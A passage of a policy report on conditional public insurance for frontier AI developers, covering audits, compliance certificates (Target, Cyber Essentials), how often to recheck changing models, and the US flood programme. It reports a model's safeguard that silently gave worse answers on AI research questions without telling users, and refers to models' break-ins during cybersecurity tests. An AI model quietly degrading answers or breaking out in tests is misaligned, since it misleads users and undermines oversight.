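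The model also assumes that someone weighs these costs and chooses to cheat. Managers who believe that an unanswered alarm protects them are not choosing to cheat, so a larger penalty may not change their behaviour. Even if every developer complied honestly, the model could not show whether the conditions reduced risk.

### Payment cards and the Target breach

Cybersecurity offers examples of each failure. Card companies require merchants to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard before they can process card payments, so the standard works as an eligibility test. In *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*, Mulligan (2014), then chief financial officer of the American retailer Target, confirmed that the security firm Trustwave had certified Target on 20 September 2013. Less than ten weeks later, thieves began stealing Target customers' card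 data. They took about 40 million card numbers and some personal details of up to 70 million people.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructed the attack from press reports and expert analyses. The thieves got in with a login stolen from a small refrigeration contractor, which reportedly relied on free anti-malware software meant for home users. The detection system Target had bought sent urgent alerts as the thieves installed their malware, but Target's security team did not respond and had not allowed the system to delete malware automatically.

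The standard may also have failed to cover the thieves' way in. It required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for remote access to payment networks. The contractor probably used a billing system that was technically separate from those networks, and Target rarely asked low-level contractors for a second proof. The thieves then moved from less sensitive parts of Target's network to its payment terminals. An auditor could have applied the rule correctly without closing this route.

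Target reported breach costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. It had a strong financial reason to respond to its alarms, so its failure to do so suggests carelessness more than a decision to fake compliance. Digital Transactions, a payments publication, noted that Target had joined a growing list of companies that reported a breach within a year of passing their annual inspection.

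Defenders of the payment card security standard can cite Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017). Verizon investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none of the companies fully complied at the time. Even in 2012, the lowest year, 11.1 per cent of the companies in Verizon's routine assessments fully complied. At that rate, about 30 of the breached companies should have been fully compliant if compliance gave no protection and they were similar to those assessed. But investigators who know that a breach happened search hard for a lapse, and in a long standard they will usually find one. Compliance probably helps, but less than Verizon's finding suggests.

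Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015) reports that only 29 per cent of companies still fully complied less than a year after passing, a more troubling finding for an insurer. Troy Leach of the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, responded to the breach findings that "security can't start and end with compliance". That is sensible advice for a merchant, but an insurer that relies on a certificate has to decide what else to check.

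### A false answer on an insurance form

In April 2022 the insurer Travelers sold a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), ICS's chief executive had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for administrators' accounts. After a ransomware attack in May, Travelers alleged that ICS had used it only for its firewall and sued to cancel the policy.

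Travelers had reason to test the logins before selling the policy, but apparently did not. ICS had disclosed that hackers broke in with an administrator's username and password in December 2020, and said it had since improved its security.

Travelers and its customer agreed in August to cancel the policy from its first day, Insurance Journal (2022) reported, so no court decided whether the customer's statement was false. Travelers might not have needed to prove that the customer lied. The law firm Taft explains in *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* that Illinois law lets an insurer void a policy over a false answer that materially affected the risk, even if the customer did not intend to deceive.

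Checking only after a loss can in theory deter faking. Public cover is worth $30 million a year to the poorer developer because it has a 1 per cent chance of saving the company $3 billion. If the government investigated every accident and refused to pay any developer that had faked compliance, the faker would lose the whole value of its cover, as if d were 1. But the accident would already have happened, and victims or taxpayers would bear at least $7 billion of an $11 billion loss. Testing the safeguards before cover began could prevent both the accident and the dispute over payment.

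### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up, sells software that helps companies gather the evidence for security certificates. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the start-up had invented evidence and written conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without real checks. The reports concerned SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. Captain Compliance, which itself sells compliance services, describes in *The Delve Scandal* an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, which allegedly contained conclusions written in advance.

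Delve denied the allegations. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's co-founder, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", and said that Delve only connects customers with independent auditors and has never signed an audit report. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve in early April. By then, no regulator had taken formal action, according to Analytics Drift, and the allegations remained unproven.

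If the allegations against Delve are true, some of its customers may have believed that they complied. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may still bear the liability. For a public insurer, one careless certifier could put billions of dollars at risk by issuing the same worthless report to several frontier developers. Unlike an ordinary customer, however, the insurer would receive every applicant's report. At very little cost, it could search the reports for identical passages and ask for the raw test records behind a sample.

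### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument

Insurers did little to make computers safer, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that they will therefore do little to make AI safer. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would identify the best security practices and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Instead, insurers relied mostly on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly, or that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to add it to some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so better security rarely lowered them.

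Competition helps explain why compliance can rise without reducing risk. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe how brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light. Insurers also often do not know which safeguards work, partly because the lawyers they provide after an attack may discourage investigators from recording which ones were in place, since such records could help someone sue the customer. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same problems and perhaps to demand "symbolic safeguards" that reduce legal exposure without reducing danger. They favour rules that make companies undergo audits and tests before anything goes wrong and report harms, and they praise SB 53's reporting requirements.

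Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, replies in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on a company's size makes the company pay for some of the risk it creates, which may discourage it from releasing AI too widely or too fast. Trout also argues that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well. American cyber insurers' losses in 2017 came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums, despite two major attacks that year, one of which cost insurers about $3 billion.

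That figure shows that the insurers charged enough, but their customers may have been no safer. Schwarcz and Wolff cite the later surge in ransomware claims as proof of how little insurers understood the risk, while Trout attributes it largely to the pandemic.

A public backstop would avoid some of these problems. It could insist on intrusive tests because no competitor would undercut it, and it could make incident records a condition of cover. But Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Their argument therefore supports gathering better evidence more clearly than any particular eligibility test.

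### Cyber Essentials

The best evidence here in favour of certificates comes from the UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which requires five basic technical controls. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the designers judged suggested controls by whether they would make a real difference against a single threat, an attacker using publicly known tools over the internet. At the basic level, organisations assess themselves and a certification body verifies their answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Certified businesses with a turnover under £20 million receive £25,000 of cyber cover, according to KnowAll's *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026).

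The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned from consultants, cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. On the day the evaluation came out, a minister put the figure at 92 per cent and said the UK government could now "prove" that the scheme worked.

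Neither figure proves that, because careful organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate. Just over 31,000 organisations held one in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. In the evaluation's surveys, users rated their concern about a cyberattack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate. Users also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway.

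The survey allows a rough test of this explanation. About 35 per cent of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Suppose uncertified organisations make 10 claims per 1,000 policies, which means certified ones make 2. If the certificate did nothing, and organisations that got it for a contract were no more careful than uncertified ones, that 35 per cent would also make 10 claims per 1,000. The average for all certified organisations would then be at least 3.5, even if the volunteers never made a claim. Since the average is 2, caution among volunteers cannot explain the whole difference.

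The test is imperfect because organisations that win government contracts may be better run, and those in the survey may differ from those in the claims data. But DSIT also cites direct evidence that the controls work, from a 2015 study by Such and colleagues. In that study, the controls mitigated 99 per cent of vulnerabilities to attacks from the internet, and none were mitigated without them. The certificate probably reduces claims, though perhaps by much less than 80 per cent.

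A broader certificate may not guarantee even these basics. The evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent said they met only some of the five controls.

Cyber Essentials works against common attacks, and insurers see enough claims each year to notice if it stops working. A backstop for AI catastrophes would not have that feedback. Cyber Essentials therefore supports the case for narrow conditions with a known purpose, such as a filter on every route to a model, more than the case for a general certificate of AI safety.

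### Making compliance harder to fake

Unannounced checks make it harder for a developer to comply only during the week of an annual inspection. If one visit had a 25 per cent chance of detecting faked compliance, two independent visits would have a chance of 1 − 0.75², or about 44 per cent, which is just enough to deter the poorer developer. But if both inspection teams used the same checklist, faked compliance that fooled the first would probably fool the second.

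Outcome tests, which check whether a safeguard works, are the best remedy for box-ticking. An inspector at Target could have set off the alarm and timed the response, rather than asking whether the company had one. At ICS, an inspector could have tried to log in to an administrator's account with only a password. An auditor could try to copy a file from an AI developer's weights server and see whether anyone noticed. These tests cannot show whether a safeguard is the right one.

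Changing the criteria makes it harder for developers to train for a test. An auditor could write new questions each year, or draw 200 at random from a secret set of 1,000. But a developer could fairly object to losing cover over a standard it had never seen, and the government could not tell whether a higher score meant a safer model or an easier test. The government could publish the subjects and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, and repeat some of them each year to make scores comparable. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that some distortion is unavoidable with any metric. Frequent changes could even worsen the neglect of unscored work, if developers moved more people from open-ended research to preparing for the next test.

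Harsh penalties can also discourage honesty. If a developer would lose its cover by admitting that an alarm went unanswered, its managers would have a good reason not to test the alarm. The government could let developers keep their cover while they fix lapses they reported promptly, and withdraw it from developers that hid them.

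## How long a pass should last when models change

A developer can pass an honest, well-designed audit in January and be a worse risk by March without breaking any of its commitments. Commercial insurance usually runs for a year, which suits buildings because they change slowly. Frontier developers replace their best models several times a year and alter existing ones in between. If one audit qualified a developer for a year of public cover, the government would soon be insuring systems that no auditor had examined.

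### What makes a pass out of date

A new model is the most obvious reason to review a pass. Further training is easier to miss, because a model can keep its name while gaining new abilities. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training total. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations is below the law's threshold of 10²⁶, but another 2 × 10²⁵ would take it over.

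The risk can also change while the model's weights stay the same. A developer might give the model new tools, let it work longer on each request or remove a filter. Anthropic offers one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Approved organisations can use Mythos, which *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes as lacking those safeguards. An auditor who tested only Fable would learn little about what a Mythos customer could do.

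Developers change safeguards after release too. When Fable 5 came out in June, it gave worse answers on some AI research questions without telling the user. Researchers objected, and DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic quickly changed the safeguard. The model now refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, and tells the user. Anthropic then corrected the system card, its published account of the model's tests and safeguards, to describe a fallback to an Opus model. The change may well have been an improvement, but part of Fable's protection now depends on an Opus model, and Anthropic updates its Opus models several times a year.

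Wider internal use can raise the risk even before a model is released. A developer might let 50 researchers question an unreleased model, and six months later have thousands of copies editing the company's own code.

Finally, people may learn something new about an existing model. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after disclosing how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Staff discovered one of the break-ins described earlier only when they searched old records, so an auditor's earlier opinion of the model could have become outdated even though the model hadn't changed.

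### One developer's launches in 2026

Suppose Anthropic had passed an audit and received a year's cover on 1 January 2026, when its latest Opus model was Opus 4.5. Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* dates the next Opus model to 5 February, five weeks later. The other dates below come from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and announcement of Fable 5.2.

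| Date in 2026 | Launch | Day of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | 36 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 148 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 160 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 205 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 244 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 271 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 280 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 313 |

Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and released Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5 during the year, bringing the total to at least eleven launches before the policy expired.

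An insurer would not need a full audit after every model release. Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as a small model for cheap, high-volume work. The company judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new concerning alignment properties in it. For models like these, a short test might be enough to confirm that an earlier audit still applied.

Anthropic's quick replacement of its Fable models is harder to excuse. It replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 after another 69. An AAL-2 audit, the second of the four assurance levels described earlier, takes several months. Auditors who began one on the day Fable 5 came out might have finished only after its successor went on sale.

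### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

The rules that a backstop might borrow already contain deadlines for reviewing frameworks and reporting changes.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Disclose a changed framework | Publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons | Same | Send it to the AI Office within five business days |
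| Report on a new model | By release | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Report on a changed model | By release, if "substantially modified" | Same | Finish the reassessment before release, if the change is material |
| Repeat the report on a leading model | No fixed date | No fixed date | Every six months, with exceptions |
| Assess internal use | Send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Continuous assessment, with tests at set trigger points |

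Under the American deadlines, an insurer would often learn of changes only after they took effect. A developer could weaken its framework on 1 March and publish the new version on 31 March, so taxpayers would have covered the developer under weaker safeguards for a month before the insurer could read about them. Both states also leave the developer to explain in its framework when a model counts as "substantially modified". New York's oversight office could use its rulemaking power to tighten this.

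The EU chapter is stricter about deliberate changes. A company must finish the full risk assessment before it releases a materially changed model, although the AI Office may receive the updated report up to five business days after the company confirms it. Samwald and colleagues also set incident deadlines according to the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health or property. The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has misused them, a case that California's reporting rules miss.

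A company can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is at least as safe as one that already complies. Under the first exception, a report could omit new knowledge about an old model, but companies must separately update a report when new developments undermine the tests behind it.

The rules can also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reports that the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic alone would launch about 20 models between reviews.

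### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous reports

A check on a fixed date is easy to enforce because nobody can argue about whether it is due. But the date does not depend on the risk. A developer could release a dangerous model the day after a check, or spend its safety engineers' time documenting a system that had not changed since the last one.

A material change can trigger a check at the right time, but only if the insurer hears about the change. The developer usually knows first, and it has a reason to call the change minor when a check would delay a launch. A trigger also won't catch a lapse that nobody at the company has noticed.

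Continuous reporting works best for simple facts that a computer can record, such as whether a filter is on. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors for 11 months. An automatic daily report on every route to the model could have exposed this on the first day, whereas a yearly check might have missed most of the period. But software can report only on the routes that someone has listed, and a feed that the developer controls needs occasional checks.

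An insurer could reasonably combine automatic reports on filters and access logs, a check before each material change, and a full check on a fixed schedule to find whatever the others missed.

### How often to check

A simple model can help estimate the length of that schedule. Suppose the insurer checks every T years, each check costs c, a compliant developer lapses at a rate of λ per year, and each year of non-compliance adds h to expected losses.

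The checks cost c/T a year. If lapses are fairly rare and equally likely on any day, a lapse starts on average halfway between two checks and lasts T/2 years until the next one. There are about λ lapses a year, so they add λ × (T/2) × h to the yearly expected loss. The total yearly cost is therefore:

c/T + hλT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

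T = √(2c/(hλ))

With c = $2 million, λ = 0.5 and h = $100 million, T is about 0.28 years, or 3.4 months. The yearly cost is then about $14 million, half for checks and half for expected losses from lapses. Yearly checks would bring that total to $27 million, and monthly checks would bring it to $26 million. Quarterly checks come within about $100,000 of the minimum, so an insurer has little to gain from calculating the exact interval.

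The figure for h means that a lapse raises the yearly chance of the $11 billion accident by 1 percentage point, costing the public layer $100 million. If the developer merely stopped using the $50 million safety measure in the running example, the chance would rise by half a point, h would be $50 million, and the best interval would be 4.8 months.

The lapse rate, λ, is mostly guesswork. Payment cards offer a rough comparison, since Verizon found that only 29 per cent of companies still fully complied less than a year after passing. If each company had lapsed at a constant rate and repaired nothing, λ would be at least 1.2 per year, and the best interval would fall to about 2.2 months. But many of those lapses were probably minor, which would make h smaller and the interval longer.

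The formula also assumes that at most one lapse is likely between checks. Without that assumption, the best interval in the main example is about 3.6 months. The model also assumes that the developer repairs each lapse as soon as a check finds it, and does not account for any extra care the developer takes because it expects a check.

A more serious assumption is that every check finds every lapse. If each check had only a 50 per cent chance of finding a lapse, the lapse would last one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval, and the insurer should check about every two months. Checking more often helps only if each check has a new chance of finding what earlier ones missed, and reusing the same checklist would not provide that.

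Lapses are also probably more common around launches, when hurried staff are more likely to skip a test or forget a filter. Adding checks around launches makes sense, but eleven full checks a year would cost $22 million, compared with $8 million for quarterly checks. The insurer could save money by using shorter checks for models like Haiku 5.5.

### What counts as a material change

For a backstop, a change could count as material if it gives an independent assessor reasonable grounds to doubt a finding that the pass relied on. This definition includes new knowledge about an unchanged model. The developer would have to report changes that might be material, and the insurer would decide whether they were.

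Suppose Cedar's model passed its audit as an assistant that drafts invoices, and Cedar then lets it pay them from customers' bank accounts. The weights have not changed, and the auditor's tests for biological knowledge are still valid. But if the model can spend up to $1 million at each of 10,000 businesses, a shared defect could now cause the $10 billion loss in the earlier example. The change is material because the audit did not examine this risk.

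Under SB 53, Cedar might not have to report the change, because its framework could define a substantial modification as further training. The EU chapter lists access to additional tools as a possible material change.

Cedar could keep its pass by limiting what the model can do. If a person had to approve anything above a total of $10,000 per business, the defect could cost at most $100 million without human approval, well within the private retention. An auditor would still need to check that the limit worked.

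| Change | Is it material? |
|---|---|
| A smaller, cheaper model goes on sale | Usually not, if short tests show that it is no more capable than an audited model and has the same filters |
| Vetted customers receive the audited model without its biology filters | Yes, if the pass relied on the filters |
| The model can work ten times longer on each request | Yes, until tests show whether it can now do something dangerous |
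| An unreleased model gains permission to edit the company's code | Yes, because it could weaken the company's security |
| A customer connects the model to a new tool | Not if the audit covered that kind of tool |
| A researcher publishes a way around an old model's filters | Yes, even though the developer changed nothing |

An AI developer cannot report every new tool that a customer connects. When Anthropic launched Opus 5 in July, 9to5Mac reported that software developers could now change Claude's tools mid-conversation. So an audit would have to cover a range of permitted tools, including the most dangerous, and the AI developer would need to block the rest or apply for a new check.

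### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid reviewing every update to a medical device that uses AI. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's guidance, announced in the Federal Register (2024), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. Under the guidance (FDA, 2024), the agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

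The agency issued a further version in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Cedar could agree a similar plan with its insurer. The plan might let Cedar retrain a filter at any time, provided that the new version blocked at least as many requests from a secret test set as the old one and covered every route to the model. The plan might also allow smaller models that scored below an audited one on tests of dangerous abilities. Cedar would record each result, and an auditor would repeat a sample of the tests at the next quarterly check. This would save money and let Cedar fix a weak filter the same day.

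The comparison has limits because software that looks for tumours in scans has one job, and doctors can check its answers against confirmed diagnoses. Nobody can list in advance everything a much larger general-purpose model will be able to do, so a plan should exclude new frontier models and any new tool that could cause losses in the public layer.

### When a failed recheck should end cover

Ending cover immediately would protect taxpayers and give developers a strong reason to stay compliant. But customers might keep using the model, which would be just as dangerous and no longer insured. A government can sometimes remove the danger. Gangwar notes that government directives kept earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market for a time. An agency that runs a reinsurance scheme may not have that power.

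A notice period gives the developer time to repair the fault. If the lapse adds $100 million a year to the public layer's expected cost, 30 days' notice costs taxpayers about $8 million. Thirty days seems reasonable for a missing document or a filter that needs retraining, but it is too long for a server that thieves could already be using. In that case, the insurer could continue cover during the notice period only if the developer disconnects the server within a day.

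Withdrawing cover only from a new model works well when the fault is confined to that model. If Cedar's latest model fails a test for biological weapons, its older model is no more dangerous than before. Removing cover from both would also discourage Cedar from testing. But a fault in Cedar's security could expose every model on the same server, including those that passed years ago.

The insurer could therefore refuse to cover new releases as soon as a developer fails, but keep covering existing systems for 30 days if the developer contains the fault. A developer that lied should lose its protection at once. The government could still compensate victims and recover the money from the company, as with an accident at an excluded developer.

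The contract would also need to specify which date determines cover. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March, the developer loses its cover in June, and the thieves use the model in an attack in September. If cover depended on the date of the damage, the government would pay nothing, even if the developer had been compliant when the theft happened. Using the date of the theft would be fairer to the developer, but it could leave taxpayers liable for damage from a stolen model for many years, and investigators might never establish when the theft happened.

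## The US flood programme as a working example

Through the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968, the US government offers flood cover only in communities (usually towns, cities or counties) that adopt minimum rules for building in flood-prone areas. The programme insures property owners directly, whereas an AI backstop would reinsure liability. But it has the main parts that a backstop with conditions would need, including a minimum standard, a reward for exceeding it, inspections, penalties and a way to rejoin after a failure. Researchers can also use its decades of claims to check whether the rules reduce losses.

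The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the programme. In 2026 it had about 4.55 million policies in more than 22,000 communities and provided over $1.3 trillion of cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026).

### What a community must do

Joining is voluntary, but residents of a community outside the programme cannot buy federal flood policies. With some exceptions, the regulations in eCFR's *General Provisions* also bar them from getting federal financial help to buy or build property in a flood zone. In communities that have joined, owners in a flood zone must buy flood insurance if they have a mortgage from a federally regulated lender. Lending rules therefore create demand for the cover, much as oil terminals do for tanker insurance.

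The building rules start from the base flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is about 26 per cent. FEMA maps the land the base flood would cover and estimates how high the water would rise. On that land, the community must require a permit for all development, and the lowest occupied floor of any new building must be at or above the expected water level. If the water would reach 10 feet above sea level and the ground is at 7 feet, the floor must be at least 3 feet off the ground. Builders can raise it on piers, walls or packed earth. An engineer often certifies the height, and a second engineer could check it in an afternoon.

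The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how communities apply these rules in Florida and Texas. GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2020) reports that when Hurricane Harvey flooded Texas in 2017, older homes that did not meet the minimum standards had the most damage. It also cites a small study of 23 Louisiana homes that their owners raised after a hurricane in 2005. The homes had significantly less damage in another hurricane seven years later.

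### When an old building must comply

Buildings older than the local rules can stay as they are until they need major work. If repairing a damaged building would cost at least 50 per cent of its market value before the damage, the owner must bring it up to the current standard. The same applies to large improvements.

Only the building's value counts. Suppose a flood damages a house worth $200,000 without its land. The owner can restore it at its old height if repairs cost $90,000, but must raise it if they cost $110,000. Federal insurance pays up to $30,000 on top of the claim to help with raising the house, but the owner still has a good reason to find a builder who will quote less than $100,000. The local official who checks the quote may be reluctant to impose a large bill on a neighbour who has just lost a home. An owner could also split one large improvement into several small ones,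 so some Florida communities add up the improvements made over several years.

The 50 per cent rule does the same job as the material-change test for AI models in the previous section, but is much easier to apply because everyone knows the threshold. It depends, however, on somebody inspecting the building before repairs start, and in one community GAO visited, officials had let owners start immediately without a permit. Almost two years after Harvey, FEMA still could not tell GAO how many damaged buildings Texas communities had assessed. Florida had better records. By December 2019, officials there had found about 2,232 substantially damaged properties after Hurricane Irma, and 86 per cent of them had been brought up to standard.

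Exempting old buildings has a lasting cost. Kousky, who studies flood insurance, reports that buildings older than the local flood maps make up a shrinking share of policies, but that their share of claims has fallen much more slowly. The effect of a similar exemption for existing AI models would probably fade faster, since developers replace their models within months.

### Probation and suspension

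FEMA responds differently to missing rules and to rules that nobody enforces, as eCFR's *Suspension of community eligibility* explains.

| What the community does | FEMA's response | Effect on residents |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to adopt adequate rules within six months of receiving flood data | Suspension | They cannot buy or renew federal policies |
| Repeals its rules or weakens them below the minimum | Suspension after 30 days' notice | Same |
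| Has adequate rules but does not enforce them | Probation after 90 days' notice | Cover continues, with a $50 surcharge on each policy |
| Does not correct the problems during probation | A chance to object, then suspension after 30 days' notice | They cannot buy or renew federal policies |

To rejoin the programme, a community suspended for failing to enforce its rules must formally promise to improve enforcement and show that it has started correcting violations. FEMA can still make it wait up to a year to see whether it keeps its promise.

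The second row would be a useful addition to an AI backstop. California lets a developer weaken its safety framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A flood community that weakens its rules below the federal minimum loses access to the programme. FEMA can enforce this because FEMA, not the community, sets the minimum.

The penalties do not follow the risk very closely. A town with excellent rules that nobody enforces may be as dangerous as a town with no rules, yet its residents keep their cover and pay $50 more. One likely reason is that FEMA can check whether a rule exists by reading a document, but must use judgement to decide whether enforcement is poor. The surcharge is also small and has not changed since 1992. The programme collects about $4.6 billion a year from policyholders, or roughly $1,000 per policy, so probation adds about 5 per cent to an average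 bill.

### The Community Rating System

Since 1990, FEMA has also rewarded communities that do more than the minimum. They earn points for 19 activities in four groups: public information, mapping and regulation, flood damage reduction, and warning and response. Every 500 points moves a community up one class and takes another 5 per cent off residents' premiums, according to FEMA's *Community Rating System*. Discounts range from zero in Class 10, the lowest, to 45 per cent in Class 1, which requires 4,500 points.

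A community with 1,600 points is in class 7 and gets a 15 per cent discount. If it earns another 400, it reaches 2,000 points, moves into class 6 and gets 20 per cent. Suppose its residents hold 10,000 policies that would cost $1,000 each at the full price. Their total discount rises from $1.5 million to $2 million a year, so the extra 400 points save residents another $500,000 a year.

However, the first 399 of those points earn no discount, so a town that can afford only a 300-point project gets nothing for it. A town that already has 1,600 points could drop 100 points' worth of work without losing any of its discount. In practice, a town might save points toward the next class, or keep some spare in case an inspector disagrees with its count.

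The sums can matter even to a large city. Philadelphia was due to enter the system in April 2026 as a class 7 community and expected this to save residents and businesses about $424,000 a year, according to *Philadelphia's Acceptance into FEMA Community Rating System Opens Doors for Discounts*, published by the Office of the Mayor. At that rate, reaching class 6 would save them another $141,000 a year. The city has to pay for the work that earns these savings, which go to policyholders.

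About 1,500 communities take part, roughly 7 per cent of those in the flood programme, but they include about three-quarters of all policyholders. To join, a community must fully comply with the minimum rules. It must recertify its activities every year, and an inspector verifies them every five years, according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Community Rating System*. Some communities in the better classes are inspected every three years. FEMA can deny the discount to an individual building that breaks the local rules, even if the rest of the community keeps it.

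### Cheap points

Under this system, communities can raise their discount without reducing risk much by choosing the cheapest activities or by stopping as soon as they cross a class boundary. Both are versions of the Goodhart effects described earlier.

Some points do not measure flood risk, because one of the system's three goals is to support the insurance programme, for instance by persuading more people to buy policies. A leaflet about flood insurance may serve that goal without protecting any house from flooding. The class therefore combines progress on several goals, and FEMA uses it to set a single discount.

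Researchers could look for the second effect by counting how many communities have each score. If communities plan around the boundaries, many scores should fall just above 2,000 and few just below. Direct evidence on communities' motives is thin. Sadiq (2014) noted that research on why communities join had looked mostly at single states. Studies of flood damage are a less direct test, because they show whether the points communities chose to earn affected losses.

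### Whether participation lowers losses

The largest of these studies, *Examining Flood Insurance Claims in the United States* (Kousky and Michel-Kerjan, 2015), analysed more than 1 million claims from 1978 to 2012. It used fixed-effects regressions, which remove lasting differences between groups before estimating the effect of a factor such as a building's height. When a flood occurred, claims as a share of the building's value were more than 15 per cent lower for homes raised above the base flood level than for other homes. Communities in the rating system also had lower claims on average.

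The 15 per cent figure may understate the benefit of raising a home. If the water stays below the floor, the owner may have nothing to claim for, and a study of claims leaves that house out.

Highfield and Brody (2017) asked more directly whether the rating system works. They compared participating communities with similar ones outside it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Studies from Texas A&M University Update Current Data on Disaster Risk Reduction*. Gourevitch and Pinter (2022), summarising the research, report a reduction in flood damage of more than 40 per cent.

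A study of Mississippi and Alabama by Frimpong and colleagues found a far smaller effect. Participation reduced damage by about 6 per cent in class 5 communities and had no effect in classes 6 to 9. The working paper *Does the Community Rating System Work?* (2018) describes how the researchers used an algorithm to match participating communities with similar ones outside the system, then followed both groups over time, controlling for location, income and other differences.

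The gap between the two results determines whether the discount saves the programme money. Suppose a class 5 community would pay $10 million in premiums without the discount, equal to its expected claims. The discount costs the programme $2.5 million a year. If participation reduces claims by 40 per cent, the programme saves $4 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million. If it reduces them by 6 per cent, the programme saves only $600,000, for a net loss of $1.9 million. Policyholders elsewhere cover that loss, because FEMA pays for the discounts by raising premiums in communities outside the system. *The distributional impact of FEMA's Community Rating System* finds that these transfers are small for most people, with 95 per cent of households gaining or losing at most 0.3 per cent of income.

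Both studies have the same problem as the Cyber Essentials figures, since careful towns may be more likely to join. But the communities with the largest discounts also tend to face the most flooding, which would make the system look worse in a simple comparison. Matching helps only with differences researchers can measure.

Gourevitch and Pinter (2023) later evaluated the system nationally in *Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation*. The Environmental Defense Fund, whose researchers took part, wrote in *FEMA's Community Rating System is Crucial in Mitigating Flood Damages* (2023) that the system had effectively reduced flood damage. Overall, the evidence suggests that participation does some good. The evidence that each extra 500 points is worth a 5 per cent discount is much weaker, and the Mississippi and Alabama result suggests that the first few classes may not be worth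 their discounts.

### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA now also bases each property's premium on its own flood risk, under a method called Risk Rating 2.0. About 66 per cent of premiums rose in the first year. Congress limits increases on a main home to 18 per cent a year, so an owner who pays $1,000 for a policy that should cost $2,000 will not pay the full price until the fifth increase. GAO estimated that it could take until 2037 for 95 per cent of policies to reach full price.

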